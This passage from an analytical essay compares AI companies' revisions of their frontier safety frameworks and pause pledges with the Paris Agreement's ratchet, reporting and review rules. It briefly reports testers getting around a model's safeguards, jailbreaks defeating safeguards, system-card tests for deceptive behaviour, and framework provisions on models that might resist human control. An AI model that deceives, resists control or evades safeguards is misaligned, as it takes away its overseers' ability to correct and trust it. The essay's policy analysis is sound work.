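Six weeks later, in version 2.2, the company narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which they were more likely to do through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than by stealing the model. The reasoning is coherent, but the company activated the third level's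 safeguards that same month, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have met the older standard.

### What replaced the pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. In a post explaining the decision, Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the company described three problems:

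1. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
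2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
3. One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic gave a further reason in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

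The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are explicitly not hard commitments.

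A firm promise to delay now applies in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
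- *Competitors are careful.* There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does.

When a close competitor has weak safeguards, the company does not promise to delay and would only "strongly consider" pausing, wording that reflects a clarification in version 3.1. The company gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, and it is also the one in which a pause would set it back most. If it went ahead because its own models added little to the existing danger, it would have to publish an analysis of the competition and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public purpose.

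Anthropic also changed how it handles uncertainty. Under the old policy, when it could not tell whether a model had reached a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Under the new one, it needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before a promise to delay takes effect. The company concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information and will have to use its best judgment.

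Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gave a central place to reasoning about competitors that the 2025 policy had partly set out in a footnote. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 also contains something close to a ratchet. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them, and will set new goals when it meets the old ones. This is weaker than Article 4.3, but unlike the Seoul text, it sets a direction for revisions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps an archive of former goals. One, set in February 2026, was to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Based on its own comparison,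 the company reported that it had met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 deadline, and removed it from the Roadmap.

### A moving threshold, reached in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports, but it reduced the group entitled to see the full text from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 staff. It said some information was too sensitive to circulate more widely in a growing company.

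Two thresholds changed as well. The one for new chemical and biological weapons had covered models that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team cause damage far worse than COVID-19. Version 3.3 broadened it to cover weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but narrowed it by requiring that a model be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's only stated reason was to "better track the threat model of concern". It is hard to tell whether the threshold became stricter overall.

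Anthropic changed its threshold for automating AI research more often, because it had trouble defining it. In version 3.0 the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. By July the company would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the previous rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely.

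Doubling the rate more than doubles a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power and three times more efficient methods in one year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two such gains in a year, for an 81-fold gain in total.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely kept progress steady, even if the rate would have halved without them and AI had therefore doubled it. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This definition is narrower, though it may well be better.

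On 10 November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

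Five days before the filing, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR, which had seen non-public data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Crossing the threshold does not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic must carry out certain security and monitoring projects, and must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and redacts important information. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing.

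Anthropic slowed down that month in ways the policy did not specifically require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It had also postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no safety incident had caused the postponement. His essay recommended a much longer waiting period for the industry, of 60 to 90 days.

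These steps count in favour of Anthropic's claim that it would hold back even without a binding promise, but its leaders chose to take them and can reverse that decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry should slow down and that governments should legislate. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

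### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version replaced this scale with two thresholds, High and Critical.

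The same version contains the competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are fairly demanding on paper, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

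Google DeepMind had added a similar clause two months earlier. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking other steps, if a model reached an early-warning level before the protections were ready. In the second version, published in February 2025, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying that they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. In September 2025 it extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and strengthened its treatment of models that might resist human control.

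In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised not to release a model at its high level of risk and to stop developing one at its critical level. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's threshold depended from the start on what rivals' models could already do, even without a separate clause about rivals.

These provisions make one company's restraint depend on another's. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower safety standards across the industry over time. If one company lowers its safeguards because a rival has none, a third can cite both to justify lowering its own, and each will have followed its own framework. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this decline but does not prevent it.

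### The changes set against a progression rule

The table lists the main changes and whether a rule like Article 4.3, applied to every part of a framework, would have allowed each one.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reasons published? | Allowed under a progression rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stronger | Yes | Yes |
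| Oct 2024 | Anthropic turns its threshold for self-copying models into a prompt for more tests | Weaker | Yes | No |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic extends the interval between full assessments from three months to six | Weaker | Yes | No |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind makes some safeguards depend on other developers | Weaker | Yes | No |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Weaker | Yes | No |
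| Apr 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Weaker | Yes | No |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Weaker | Yes | No |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Stronger | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic limits its pause pledge to two competitive situations | Weaker | Yes | No |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Stronger | Yes | Yes |
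| Apr 2026 | Anthropic lets its Trust request outside reviews | Stronger | Change described without a reason | Yes |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for new biological weapons | Mixed | In one phrase | Unclear |
| By June 2026 | Meta weakens or drops its pause pledge, according to FLI | Weaker | Unconfirmed | No |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated AI research | Weaker | Yes | No |

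Companies published reasons for at least eight of the nine changes that weakened their pledges, so those eight appear to satisfy the Seoul rule on revision. A progression rule would have prohibited all nine.

Anthropic may be less changeable than it looks in the table, since it publishes a detailed changelog and its rivals' changes are harder to trace. Stelling and colleagues argued that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a changelog and reasons. Few of the changes in the table are pure retreats. Dropping a badly chosen threshold can free staff to work on a more serious danger, but a rule against weakening pledges would forbid this if applied line by line.

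The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reached a harsher judgment. The index draws on grades from seven outside reviewers for nine companies. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, and that some had cited competitors. The reviewers compared this to moving goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. FLI also credited the leading companies with publishing fuller frameworks.

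Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This hardly affects the finding about Anthropic, because the company's own documents show the change. The finding about Meta depends more on the reviewers' interpretation.

FLI noticed a related shift in what companies say about slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. They all assumed that several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, would stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first or defined what would start or end the pause.

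### Would a stricter rule have produced better pledges?

Companies wrote their first frameworks before they knew much about the risks. Anthropic, for example, later decided that it had set its threshold for self-copying models too low. Under a strict ratchet, which only lets pledges get tighter, it would have had to keep applying heavy safeguards to a danger it no longer believed in. A company that foresaw this would have left the threshold out. Planned economies had a similar problem. Factory managers who exceeded their quota received a higher one the next year, so they learned to hold back.

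In 2026, Anthropic could have kept its old pledge and defined the later safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy. It rejected that option because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. A rule against weakening pledges would put a company under pressure to loosen its definitions instead, and outsiders would find this hard to catch because the pledge would look unchanged.

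Some evidence suggests that countries have pledged cautiously under the Paris Agreement too. India promised in 2015 that 40% of its electricity capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, and reached that level in 2021. China reached its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity in 2024. Cheap solar panels partly explain why both countries met their targets early, but both governments had clearly set cautious targets.

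A ratchet that carries no penalty should do little to deter ambitious pledges. A government that offers a weaker NDC faces little more than criticism, so it can start high without much risk. Similarly, Anthropic can set ambitious goals in its Roadmap because it has said in advance that it may miss them, though it would have to admit any miss openly.

A better-designed rule might let a company change its methods freely while keeping the amount of risk it will accept fixed. Anthropic could then test less often, or drop a badly chosen threshold, without breaking the rule, as long as it did not accept a greater chance of catastrophe. But such a rule needs a stated risk tolerance, which Stelling and colleagues found that companies had barely begun to define. It also would not answer Anthropic's argument that a company should sometimes accept more risk from its own models when its competitors are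 reckless.

### How well the Paris ratchet has worked

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares national pledges with the treaty's temperature goals in its annual *Emissions Gap Report*. In 2015, UNEP estimated that the first round of pledges would lead to warming of about 3 to 3.5 °C this century if governments carried them out in full. In November 2025, its estimate was 2.3 to 2.5 °C. The lower end applies only if developing countries receive the support that some of their pledges depend on.

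The warming projected under countries' pledges fell by about a degree in ten years, but it was still well above the treaty's goal. Nobody can say how much of this fall the ratchet caused, because wind, solar and batteries also became much cheaper, which made stronger pledges easier to offer. About 0.1 °C of the improvement since UNEP's 2024 estimate of 2.6 to 2.8 °C came from a change in method, and UNEP expected the United States' withdrawal to cancel another 0.1 °C. Under the policies already in place, warming would reach about 2.8 °C.

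When updated pledges were due in 2020, Japan and Australia resubmitted their 2015 targets without raising them. Japan raised its target in 2021, and Australia did so in 2022 after a change of government.

Brazil weakened its pledge in December 2020. It still promised to cut emissions by 43% between 2005 and 2030, but it raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes, so the same percentage allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Re-estimating past emissions is normal, as the UK's practice shows, but keeping the same ambition would have required a higher percentage. Analysts spotted the change quickly because finding it took one multiplication. No treaty body overruled Brazil, and it restored the original limit in 2023 under a new president.

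Mexico did something similar in 2020, when it raised its forecast of 2030 emissions but kept the same percentage cut. Greenpeace sued in Mexico, where a court suspended the new pledge in 2021.

The United States made the largest retreat by leaving the Paris Agreement. It withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026, and the treaty's rules about progression do not apply to a government outside it. An AI company can promise less and remain a signatory to the Seoul commitments if it rewrites its framework and publishes its reasons.

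## What each party must report and who checks the reports

Governments in the Paris Agreement report on their climate pledges every two years, using a common format, and a UN office publishes the reports. Experts from other countries check them, but may not comment on whether a pledge is ambitious enough. The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to be transparent, but each company decides what to publish, when, and whether outsiders may check it. Several publish long documents, and some have shown outsiders data that the public can't see.

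### What a government has to report

The detailed rules for the enhanced transparency framework are in the Paris Rulebook's decision on transparency, the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*. Each government files a biennial transparency report, which can have five parts:

- A national inventory of the greenhouse gases the country emits and absorbs. Every party must provide this.
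- The information needed to track progress towards its NDC, also compulsory.
- The effects of climate change on the country and how it is adapting to them. This is recommended.
- The money, technology and training it gives to developing countries. Developed countries must report this.
- The support it needs and has received, which developing countries should report.

The least developed countries and small island states, 75 parties in all, may file at their discretion.

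The inventory matters most for checking a pledge like the UK's. Statisticians calculate most of it by multiplying the amount of each activity by the emissions it typically causes. If a country's power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory shows 24 million tonnes. Governments must use the IPCC's methods or explain why a national method suits their circumstances better. They must also identify the largest sources, which together account for 95% of emissions, and should use the more precise methods for these. When they change a method, they must recalculate earlier years so that the change doesn't look like a cut in emissions.

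Governments must also explain gaps in the tables. Where a figure is missing, they enter a code for the general reason, for example that the activity doesn't occur in the country, that nobody has estimated its emissions, or that the number is confidential.

Developing countries that lack the staff or data may use looser versions of some rules. They decide for themselves whether they need to, but they must name the constraint and estimate when they will overcome it.

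### How many reports arrived

The first biennial transparency reports under the Paris Agreement were due by 31 December 2024. Parties had submitted 86 by then, according to *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (Moosmann, 2025), a paper from the German research institute Öko-Institut. Of the 120 parties required to report, 73 (61%) met the deadline. The other 13 reports came from countries for which reporting was optional. Ten of the 43 mostly industrialised countries that had reported detailed data to the UN for years missed the deadline, although several sent a greenhouse gas inventory. Uzbekistan's report at first contained only an inventory chapter.

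Moosmann suggested that limited resources, slow approval and trouble with the UN's reporting software may have caused the delays, but did not study the reasons. The software was still changing in December 2024.

Most of the latecomers have since filed. In the presentation *Transparency Outlook*, Jigme (2026), an official at the UN climate secretariat, counted 129 reports by late February 2026. That July, 105 parties had submitted everything required of them and 14 had not, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The next reports are due on 31 December 2026, and Colombia was the first to file, on 8 August (UNFCCC, *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report*, 2026).

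### What the expert reviewers do and what they may not say

The secretariat then organises a review, which should take no more than 12 months:

1. At least ten weeks before the main review week, the secretariat picks a team from a roster of experts, most of them nominated by governments. One lead reviewer comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The same team can't review a country twice in a row.
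2. The team sends its first questions at least four weeks ahead, and the government should answer within two weeks.
3. During the review week the team goes through the report. It visits the country for the first report, and again for the one that shows whether the government achieved its NDC. Developing countries that need flexibility may choose a remote review.
4. At the end of the week the team gives the government a draft list of improvements. Where the government has fallen short of a binding rule, the team makes a "recommendation". For the rest it offers an "encouragement".
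5. The team drafts its report within two months, the government comments, and the secretariat publishes the final version.

Experts spent five days in Lisbon in March 2026 reviewing Portugal's first report. Jigme counted 50 reviews in 2025. At that rate, reviewing the 129 reports would take more than two and a half years, longer than the gap between rounds of reports. The secretariat planned 32 reviews for the first quarter of 2026, so it may be catching up.

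Under the rules, reviewers may not make political judgments. They may not assess whether an NDC is adequate or appropriate, or whether the government's domestic policies or its support for poorer countries are adequate. If a developing country claims that it lacks the capacity to meet a rule, reviewers must accept the claim.

In the UK's case, reviewers could find that the inventory left out a source of methane, or that the government had calculated its progress towards the 81% cut inconsistently, but they could not tell the government that 81% was too low. This limit fits a treaty in which each country chooses its own target, and many governments would probably have refused reviewers with wider powers. Independent analysts such as Climate Action Tracker do judge whether targets are high enough, but they have no mandate from governments.

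A government may, however, give reviewers confidential information that the public can't see, and should explain why it needs protection. The reviewers must keep it secret, even after the review ends. A government can therefore withhold information from the public and still let outsiders check its figures.

### Questions from other governments

After the expert review, each government answers questions from the others in a process the treaty calls a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress." Any party can submit written questions through an online platform that opens three months before the meeting. The government under discussion should reply in writing a month before the meeting. At the meeting, it gives a presentation and takes more questions. Registered observers attend, and a video is available to the public.

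In June 2026, 37 countries went through this questioning in Bonn, including China, Brazil, Germany and the Maldives. The UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) counts 148 questions from 25 parties, an average of four per country. About half concerned policies to cut emissions and how countries were carrying out their NDCs. This is fairly light scrutiny, but the answers are public, so journalists and campaigners can use them.

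The meetings are also running late. Another 37 countries were due to take part in November 2026, and the UNFCCC expected 108 to still be waiting after that. Once a government's report is a year overdue, the secretariat schedules that government for a session anyway.

### What happens when a report is missing

The Article 15 committee, whose members serve as individual experts, deals with missing documents. Two members come from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries, according to the Gender Climate Tracker's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*, which reproduces the committee's founding rules. Members try to decide by consensus and vote only as a last resort. A decision then needs the support of three-quarters of those voting.

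The committee can open a case on its own initiative when a government hasn't submitted an NDC or a compulsory report, or hasn't taken part in the multilateral session. It can also look into reports with "significant and persistent" inconsistencies, although in mid-2026 it was still working out which inconsistencies would qualify.

In April 2025 the committee opened cases against 37 parties that had missed the end-of-2024 deadline for reports and 171 that had not submitted NDCs. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) lists the parties' explanations, including shortages of money, staff and data, changes of government and armed conflict. The committee wrote to these governments, asked for their plans and offered to put them in touch with bodies that could help. That autumn it consulted four of them, holding every meeting online because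 it had no money to meet in person. It also reminded governments that it could not change the deadlines.

Twenty-eight parties had reports outstanding in October 2025, and 14 did in July 2026. The American think tank C2ES, in *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), credits the committee with a significant increase in compliance, mainly because 106 NDCs arrived after it intervened. Some of those governments would probably have filed anyway.

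The committee can do little when a government doesn't reply. By October 2025, more than 45 parties had sent it no information about their overdue pledges or reports. In July 2026, Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that twelve countries had ignored the committee's repeated questions about missing NDCs. In response, the committee invited them to its next meeting.

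### What Seoul commitments VII and VIII require

Commitment VII begins with a duty for signatories, who "will" be transparent with the public about how they are implementing commitments I to VI. Taken at face value, this covers how a company assesses risks, how close its models are to its thresholds, what safeguards it uses and who is responsible for them. But the text doesn't specify whether a company must report on each model or can describe its procedures in general terms.

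The duty has two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. For example, a full set of test questions about biological weapons could help someone make one, and exact figures for a company's computing power would help its competitors. The text adds the qualifier "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it is unclear whether this applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however small, would justify withholding information. Under either reading, the company itself decides whether an exception applies.

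Companies should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors", including their home government or a body it appoints, "as appropriate". Paris reviewers also receive confidential information, but the Seoul provision is a recommendation, and the company has a say in who counts as trusted. An American company would share its information with the US government, Zhipu with the Chinese government and G42 with the Emirati government, so no one would necessarily see the confidential material of all twenty signatories.

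Under commitment VIII, companies must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. A company that involves none of these groups could comply by saying so. But the commitment goes further than the Paris rules in one respect, because it contemplates outsiders judging whether the framework is adequate, while Paris reviewers may not judge the adequacy of an NDC.

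Taken together, the two commitments leave out most of what makes the climate reports comparable:

- **A common format.** Without standard headings or tables, a reader has to know what a company might have reported to notice that it is missing.
- **Dates.** The text's only deadline, in February 2025, applied to the safety frameworks. There is none for reports on how companies apply them.
- **A recipient.** Companies publish on their own websites, and no office collects the documents or notes which ones never appeared.
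- **A reviewer.** Nobody has the job of reading the reports and asking questions that the companies must answer.

### The documents companies publish

AI companies partly filled this gap with model cards, which predate the commitments. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short card with each machine-learning model, describing its intended uses and how well it performed in tests. The cards for today's leading models, which several companies call system cards, can run to hundreds of pages. They typically cover tests for dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and signs of deceptive behaviour. Many also include the company's conclusion about whether the model reached the company's own thresholds.

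A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, which makes the card a good record of why the company thought the release was safe. The card is less useful for risks that arise earlier, because a company may use a model internally for months before release. The company also chooses the tests and decides which results to include. Companies sometimes publish the cards late or not at all.

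Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a climate report, because the company has promised them at regular intervals and they are meant to assess the overall risk from its models. Its promise to disclose every redaction also resembles governments' practice of marking figures as confidential.

METR, an outside reviewer, had seen non-public data when it reviewed one of these reports, so it could raise the possibility that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A Paris review team could not have questioned a government's judgment so directly. But the UN secretariat picks the Paris reviewers, while Anthropic helps choose its own.

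Companies can also report through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that supports the process, opened a questionnaire about how companies apply the code. The questionnaire covers risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI-generated content, research, and benefits to society. The OECD published the first answers that April. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology and telecoms firms.

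This provides a common format and a recipient for reports, both of which the Seoul text lacks. But the questions are mostly about a company's practices, so the answers give little information about how dangerous a particular model is. Companies write their own answers, and no expert team sends questions back as one does under the Paris Agreement.

| Document | Format | When it appears | Who receives it | Who checks it |
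| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate transparency report | Common rules and tables | Every two years | UN secretariat, which publishes it | Experts from other countries, then other governments |
| System card | Company's choice | Usually with a model's release | The public | Nobody by rule; outsiders may contribute tests |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic's own | Every three to six months | The public, with redactions | An outside reviewer in some cases |
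| Hiroshima report | OECD questionnaire | Voluntary | OECD, which publishes it | No expert review |

Laws in California and the European Union have since made some reporting by AI companies compulsory.

### Testing by governments and outside evaluators

Government institutes can provide another check by testing models themselves. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The evaluation covered its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American testers also got around its built-in safeguards in most cases. Readers have more reason to believe this result when it comes from testers who don't sell the model than when it appears only in Anthropic's own system card.

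Institutes need a company's agreement to test its models, so they may test one model and not the next, whereas a Paris review automatically follows each report. Institutes also have limited time to test before a release, and they don't always publish their findings. Readers therefore learn little from a system card's statement that an institute tested the model unless the card also describes the institute's access and conclusions.

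### What a reader could check about Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic judged in a system card, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold. The card illustrates the limits on what outside readers can learn from such a document.

A reader could confirm that the company had made this assessment and see how confident the company was in it. Anyone with access to the model could run public tests on it or try to break its safeguards, but neither would answer the question about automation.

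To check whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, an outsider would need to watch it do their work with the company's internal tools, probably for months. To check whether automation had doubled the pace of AI progress, they would need Anthropic's records of how much computing power it had used and how much more efficient its methods had become, and a way to separate AI's contribution from people's. A company has commercial reasons to keep this information private. The comparable figures in a climate report, such as how much coal a country burned, are usually in public statistics.

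The day after giving that assessment, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card covered one model and the filing covered the whole company. But someone who read only the card could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. Climate reports avoid this problem because they cover the whole country rather than a single power station.

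### Evaluators inside the companies

In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could in principle see most of what outsiders could not examine through the Mythos 5.2 card: models still in training, versions without safeguards, and the way staff use them. The closest equivalent in the Paris system is the in-country visit, which lasts about a week and may happen only twice in ten years. AI models change much faster than national emissions, so a permanent evaluator makes sense.

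How much the public gains from outside evaluation will depend on its terms. An evaluator would resemble an internal auditor if the company selected and paid it and had to approve anything it published. Its work could still improve the company's decisions, but readers would have to trust the company's account of the findings. The Paris rules offer one way around this, since they let reviewers see confidential data but require the secretariat to publish the reviewers' report. An equivalent rule for AI companies would let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's approval, even if they concluded that a threshold had been crossed.

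## Who takes stock of the whole

Under the Paris Agreement, governments hold a global stocktake every five years to assess jointly whether everyone's promises together are enough. Nobody has that job for the Seoul commitments, although scientists and campaign groups do parts of it. An evaluator inside an AI company might establish that the company was keeping its promises, and expert reviewers can check one country's climate reports, but neither can tell whether the combined promises are enough.

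### Evidence first, then politics

Article 14 requires the parties to take stock of their collective progress on cutting emissions, adapting to climate change and supporting poorer countries. The outcome "shall inform" governments when they update their NDCs, but no government has to change its pledge because of it.

Governments agreed on the procedure at Katowice in 2018. The UNFCCC text of that decision divides the work into three stages:

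1. *Gathering information.* The secretariat collects governments' reports and NDCs, the latest IPCC assessments and submissions from outside organisations. It condenses them into synthesis reports, one of which estimates the overall effect of the NDCs. This stage normally ends at least six months before the final conference.
2. *Technical assessment.* Delegates and experts discuss the evidence in round tables and workshops over two or three negotiating sessions. Two facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, run the discussions and write a factual summary.
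3. *Political conclusion.* Governments discuss the summary at high-level events during the annual UN climate conference, then negotiate a decision or declaration.

Under the same decision, a stocktake's outputs should "have no individual Party focus" and should not prescribe policies. Evidence on fairness enters the stocktake as each government described it in its own NDC. WRI's *7.1. Technical Details*, an environmental think tank's guide to the rules, confirms that the stocktake does not assess any single country's efforts or NDC.

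This restriction made the exercise acceptable to governments, which adopt the conclusions by consensus and could block any sentence that criticised them. Groups of countries have less protection from criticism. In the first stocktake, governments noted with concern that developed countries had not cut their emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020, as the IPCC had indicated they needed to.

### What governments concluded in Dubai

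The first stocktake ended at the Dubai climate conference on 13 December 2023. The decision is in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2024), and its main finding is that the parties were "not yet collectively on track" to meet the treaty's goals.

To limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut emissions from 2019 levels by 43% by 2030 and by 60% by 2035. The NDCs would cut them by only about 2% by 2030, or 5.3% if governments also carried out every conditional part. Governments were not on course to meet even these pledges, because the policies they had put in place by the end of 2020 would lead to higher emissions than the NDCs implied.

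The decision then called on parties to contribute to eight global efforts, including tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". According to *Global stocktake outcome adopted over North-South divide* (Bomzan and Raman, 2023), it was the first decision under the UN climate convention to include such a call on fossil fuels.

The call was cautious. Each country would contribute "in a nationally determined manner", so the decision did not set each country's share of the tripling of renewable energy capacity, or whose oil and gas production should fall first. The next paragraph allowed a role for "transitional fuels", a phrase usually taken to mean natural gas.

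Governments also asked parties to strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2024 where necessary, and encouraged them to submit next NDCs that cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases and are consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

### How far the next pledges answered

The pledges (NDCs) due in 2025 were the first in which parties had to explain how a stocktake had informed them. A UN synthesis covered 64 of these pledges. According to IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs*, governments said in 88% of them that the stocktake had informed the pledge, and in 80% they explained how. The UN secretariat warned that 64 pledges were too few to support conclusions about the whole world.

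A government can say that the stocktake informed its pledge even if it changed nothing in the pledge as a result. C2ES's *NDCs 3.0*, which examined the pledges submitted by 21 August 2025, found that some governments had used the stocktake's Dubai outcome as a framework while others barely mentioned it. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments never adopted, counted 167 parties with new NDCs by 18 November 2026. It projected warming of around 2.6 °C even if all of them kept their pledges.

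It is hard to say how much the stocktake contributed, as with the ratchet as a whole, but asking governments to explain its influence probably made some of them go through the Dubai list.

Governments could not agree to repeat the call on fossil fuels at COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels but referred to carbon capture and storage, which opponents feared would become an excuse to keep producing fossil fuels. Talks ran almost 50 hours over time and ended without an overarching decision, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

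Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they report threatened to walk out unless the text repeated the Dubai wording. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. But Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also lists the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries among those that rejected the text. The Dubai decision remains in force.

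### Preparing the second stocktake

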